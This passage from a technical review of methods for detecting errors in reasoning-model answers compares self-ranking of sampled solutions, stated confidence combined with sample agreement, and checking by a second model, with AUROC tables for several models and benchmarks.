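3. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results, gives each solution a strength θ. The probability that solution i beats solution j is exp(θ_i) / (exp(θ_i) + exp(θ_j)).
4. PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, turns these probabilities into a share for each solution. The shares add up to 1.
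5. The program repeats the comparisons and the ranking until it has five rankings.

Let π_m be the shares in trial m, π̄ their average over the trials and H the Shannon entropy. The method then computes two numbers:

within-trial ambiguity = average of H(π_m)

across-trial instability = H(π̄) − average of H(π_m)

Suppose there were two solutions and two trials, with shares of 0.8 and 0.2 in one trial and 0.2 and 0.8 in the other. The ambiguity would be 0.50 and the instability 0.19. If each solution had a share of 0.5 in both trials, the ambiguity would be 0.69 and the instability 0.

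The ranking might be unstable when five solutions reach the same wrong answer through different mistakes. But if all five contain the same misreading, they may differ little in quality. The model could then rank them consistently by style, leaving the error undetected.

The table gives the AUROC of across-trial instability, answer entropy and the sum of the two. Math-Synth contains 993 arithmetic problems that the researchers generated, and MATH-500 contains competition problems.

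| Model | Math-Synth, ranking | Math-Synth, entropy | Math-Synth, both | MATH-500, ranking | MATH-500, entropy | MATH-500, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.936 | 0.989 | 0.990 | 0.789 | 0.816 | 0.843 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.837 | 0.899 | 0.924 | 0.640 | 0.759 | 0.784 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.668 | 0.958 | 0.956 | 0.529 | 0.694 | 0.718 |
| Amazon Nova Premier | 0.841 | 0.948 | 0.998 | 0.609 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
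| Qwen 3 32B | 0.656 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.608 | 0.817 | 0.853 |

Chaudhury and colleagues count a question as unreliable if any of the five samples is wrong. This definition inflates their AUROCs, as with the ten puzzles in the section on evaluation. It probably explains much of answer entropy's AUROC of 0.94 for Qwen 3 32B on TruthfulQA.

We can use the same definition to estimate how many of the errors were unanimous. If all five samples are right, they should agree, so u is 1 and the AUROC of answer entropy is 1 − c/2. On MATH-500, this implies that 32% to 61% of the unreliable questions had a unanimous wrong answer, depending on the model. The true shares may be lower, because a program can count two forms of the same right answer as different answers.

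Adding the ranking can then help only by separating unanimous errors from right answers. Judging from the combined scores, it does this only weakly on MATH-500, with an AUROC of roughly 0.54 to 0.60. Nova Premier on Math-Synth is an exception at about 0.98, so far above the other results that it may have a different cause, such as responses without a readable answer.

The ranking did not always help. On AMC-23, another set of competition problems, answer entropy alone already had an AUROC of 1.00 for all five models. Yet the paper reports one of its largest gains there, with the area under an accuracy-coverage curve rising from 0.584 to 0.718 for Nova Premier. If both measures used the same labels, a perfect AUROC would leave no room for improvement, so the gain probably comes from how the calculation treats ties or partly correct questions. On HotpotQA, which asks factual questions that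 combine several sources, adding the ranking lowered this area from 0.839 to 0.742 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked its five solutions almost equally.

To check that the preferences mattered, the researchers replaced them with random ones on Math-Synth. The average AUROC of across-trial instability fell from 0.81 to 0.57. DeepSeek R1's AUROC was still 0.75, so part of that model's score came from something other than its preferences.

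Despite the paper's title, five of its eight datasets are mathematical, and the others test knowledge, misconceptions and factual retrieval. None consists of logic puzzles. The method also requires a lot of computation. For each question, the model generates five solutions and makes 20 comparisons of two solutions each, so it rereads the equivalent of 40 solutions. Using ten solutions instead of five made the results worse on AIME problems, which the researchers attribute to sampling noise.

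### Combining stated confidence with agreement

A cheaper option is to ask for a confidence estimate with each sample. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested this with three open reasoning models on 17 tasks in mathematics, science and the humanities. They averaged the stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer, then took the mean of this number and the agreement share:

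combined confidence = ½ · agreement share + ½ · average stated confidence

If two samples agree and both state 90%, the result is 0.95. If they agree and both state 60%, it is 0.80, and if they disagree and both state 90%, it is 0.70. Unanimous answers can therefore get different scores, so the limit on agreement metrics doesn't apply.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over the models and the tasks in each area.

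| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

In all three areas, the combined score did better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. The exact weights mattered little, as long as both signals contributed to the score. Each additional sample requires another long trace, so using two samples instead of eight greatly reduces computation.

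Del and colleagues conclude that the two signals complement each other most in mathematics, where combining two samples gained 0.129 over a single stated confidence. Much of that gain comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts for a third of the average. The gain was 0.23 on AIME, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 on the two larger mathematics sets. Without AIME, the average gain would be about 0.08, close to the 0.064 in science and the humanities.

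Stated confidence can help detect errors repeated in every sample. For Qwen3-30B on GSM8K arithmetic, agreement over eight samples had an AUROC of only 0.597. If nearly all the right answers were unanimous, about 80% of the wrong ones must have been too. Stated confidence over eight samples reached 0.777, so it must have separated many of those unanimous errors from right answers. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

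Nan and colleagues had found the opposite on GSM8K, where agreement was a much better signal than stated confidence. They tested Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o, which don't normally write long reasoning traces. Del and colleagues compared long and short reasoning in a single model, gpt-oss-20b, and found that agreement was a much weaker signal with long reasoning. A model that compares several possible answers within one trace may produce the same final answer each time, leaving less disagreement to measure.

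### Bias in stated confidence

Stated confidence is useful only if it varies with correctness, and models often report high confidence in wrong answers, as Müller and colleagues found for science questions. However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models, including on factual questions that both kinds answer correctly about equally often.

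A model may also give high confidence too readily to any answer it is shown. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) tested this by having Qwen3-8B rate its confidence in ten possible answers to each question, one at a time. The sum of the ten confidences tended to be higher on questions the model got wrong. High confidence in one answer is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is correct if the model would also give high confidence to the alternatives.

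In a logic puzzle, the possible answers are known and exactly one is right, so it is easy to check whether the model's probabilities add up to 100%. Suppose a puzzle asks which boat came third, and the model gives the Plover 90%, the Heron 80% and the Kestrel 70%. These add up to 240%, and dividing each by the total reduces the Plover's probability to 37.5%. This correction can't fix the error if the model is wrongly sure of the Heron and rejects every other boat.

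The way researchers convert confidence into a score can also cause errors. Chaudhury and colleagues included a stated-confidence baseline with AUROCs as low as 0.14, meaning it usually ranked answers the wrong way round. They describe a model that judges whether each solution passes or fails and gives its confidence in that verdict. The uncertainty is 1 minus this confidence, whatever the verdict, so a solution the model was certain had failed would get an uncertainty of 0. This could explain the reversed rankings.

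*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested stated confidence on 400 puzzles from RiddleBench, which covers deduction, constraints and spatial reasoning. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of success before attempting each puzzle and rated their answer afterwards.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.679 | 0.690 | 0.483 | 0.286 |
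| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.341 | 0.472 |

Stated confidence has an AUROC of about 0.69 after solving for both models, so it carries some information about errors on logic puzzles. It is almost useless as a probability, since it differs from the actual accuracy by 29 to 47 percentage points on average.

On these puzzles, Claude's confidence estimates were better calibrated before solving than after, and probably ranked the puzzles better too, although the intervals overlap. This doesn't support Kale's conclusion that confidence after solving is generally more informative. An estimate made before solving can only reflect how hard the puzzle looks. If rating a finished answer adds nothing, the model is probably still judging the puzzle's difficulty rather than its specific mistake. In mathematics, however, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.500 before solving to 0.791 after.

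*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that confidence after answering was usually better than confidence before answering, though the gains were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics. On its logic questions, classifiers trained on hidden states did better than stated confidence. Asking a model how confident it is may therefore miss some of the information about errors in its hidden states.

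### Checking by a second model

If one model repeats an error, a different model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors. They then had a second model read each answer and trained a classifier on its hidden states. Combining this classifier with the one for the original model raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 when the classifiers were trained and tested on different datasets. The second model doesn't need to generate any text, but its hidden states have to be accessible.

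A user without that access can have the second model solve the puzzle and compare the answers. How well this works depends on the number of possible answers. Suppose the second model gets 10% of the puzzles wrong, independently of the first. On a truth-teller puzzle, it would match 10% of the first model's errors, because there is only one wrong answer. On a seven-object tracking puzzle, it would match fewer than 2% if the errors were random. In both cases, it would also disagree with 10% of the first model's right answers. Models that misread the same clue would share far more errors.

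In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) instead had 37 open models judge finished answers on nine tasks, including Sudoku and 3SAT (choosing true or false for each variable so that every condition in a list holds). Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when models checked their own answers. Strong models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family. One possible reason is that reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from older families.

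Lu and colleagues measure a checker's value by its verifier gain:

gain = (share of accepted answers that are right) − (solver's accuracy)

They interpret this as the improvement from drawing new answers until the checker accepts one. That interpretation fails when errors repeat. Suppose a model is always right on half of the puzzles and always gives the same wrong answer on the rest. A checker that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones has a gain of 25 percentage points, because 75% of the answers it accepts are right, compared with 50% of all answers. But drawing more answers would not fix any of the puzzles the model gets wrong, because every new answer would be the same. The checker is still useful if the user discards the answers it rejects.

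A second model can also have the same weaknesses as the first. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that when an error is both repeated and highly probable, only a judge from an independent provider can detect it from outputs. In the paper's tests on factual questions, even such a judge wasn't always better overall. For GPT-4o on trivia, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.651, compared with 0.653 for the best agreement score and 0.675 for the best token-probability score. On unanswerable questions, all three approaches were close to chance. Logic puzzles suit a judge better because they contain all the information it needs.

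### The cost of checking and the evidence from puzzles

A checker that writes out its reasoning may add about as much text as another sample. Checking only the doubtful answers, as Wen and colleagues did on object tracking, would take less computation, but it would miss repeated errors.

The second model can catch repeated errors only if it checks the unanimous answers, which are usually the majority. In the experiment by Arana and colleagues, 40 of the 421 unanimous answers were wrong. If a checker caught 70% of those errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the right answers, about 12 errors would remain among 355 accepted answers. The error rate would fall from 9.5% to 3.4%, but this would require 421 checks and 38 right answers would be rejected.

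Having the same model do the checking is harder to justify. Del and colleagues had their models reread and rate each full trace, which gave an AUROC of at most 0.738 in mathematics. Drawing a second sample and combining the agreement between the two samples with the model's stated confidence gave 0.842 without a separate checking pass.

How much a checker helps also depends on the puzzle. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku and 3SAT than on factual questions, and point out that a finished Sudoku or 3SAT solution is much easier to check than to find. Logical deduction is similar if the model gives the complete order, because the checker only has to compare it with each clue, and so are knights-and-knaves puzzles if the model states who is lying. In object tracking, however, checking who holds the coin means carrying out the swaps again. A checker that reads the original trace may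 also copy its mistake, so on tracking puzzles it may be safer to have the second model solve the puzzle from scratch.

Comparing reasoning traces is one of the few other remedies with results on one of the three puzzles. The RACE score, introduced by Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*, adds up four quantities:

- how often steps in the main trace contradict the other samples
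- the spread of the final answers
- how poorly the main trace predicts those answers
- how many of the names in the trace are missing from a summary of its essential steps

When the answers are unanimous, the other three parts can still vary. The method was designed for factual questions, and it did only slightly better than chance in the previously described object tracking test without final answers.

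The studies of self-ranking and of combined confidence and agreement did not include logic puzzles. The combined score would take much less computation to try than self-ranking, because it needs only two samples per puzzle, each with a confidence estimate.
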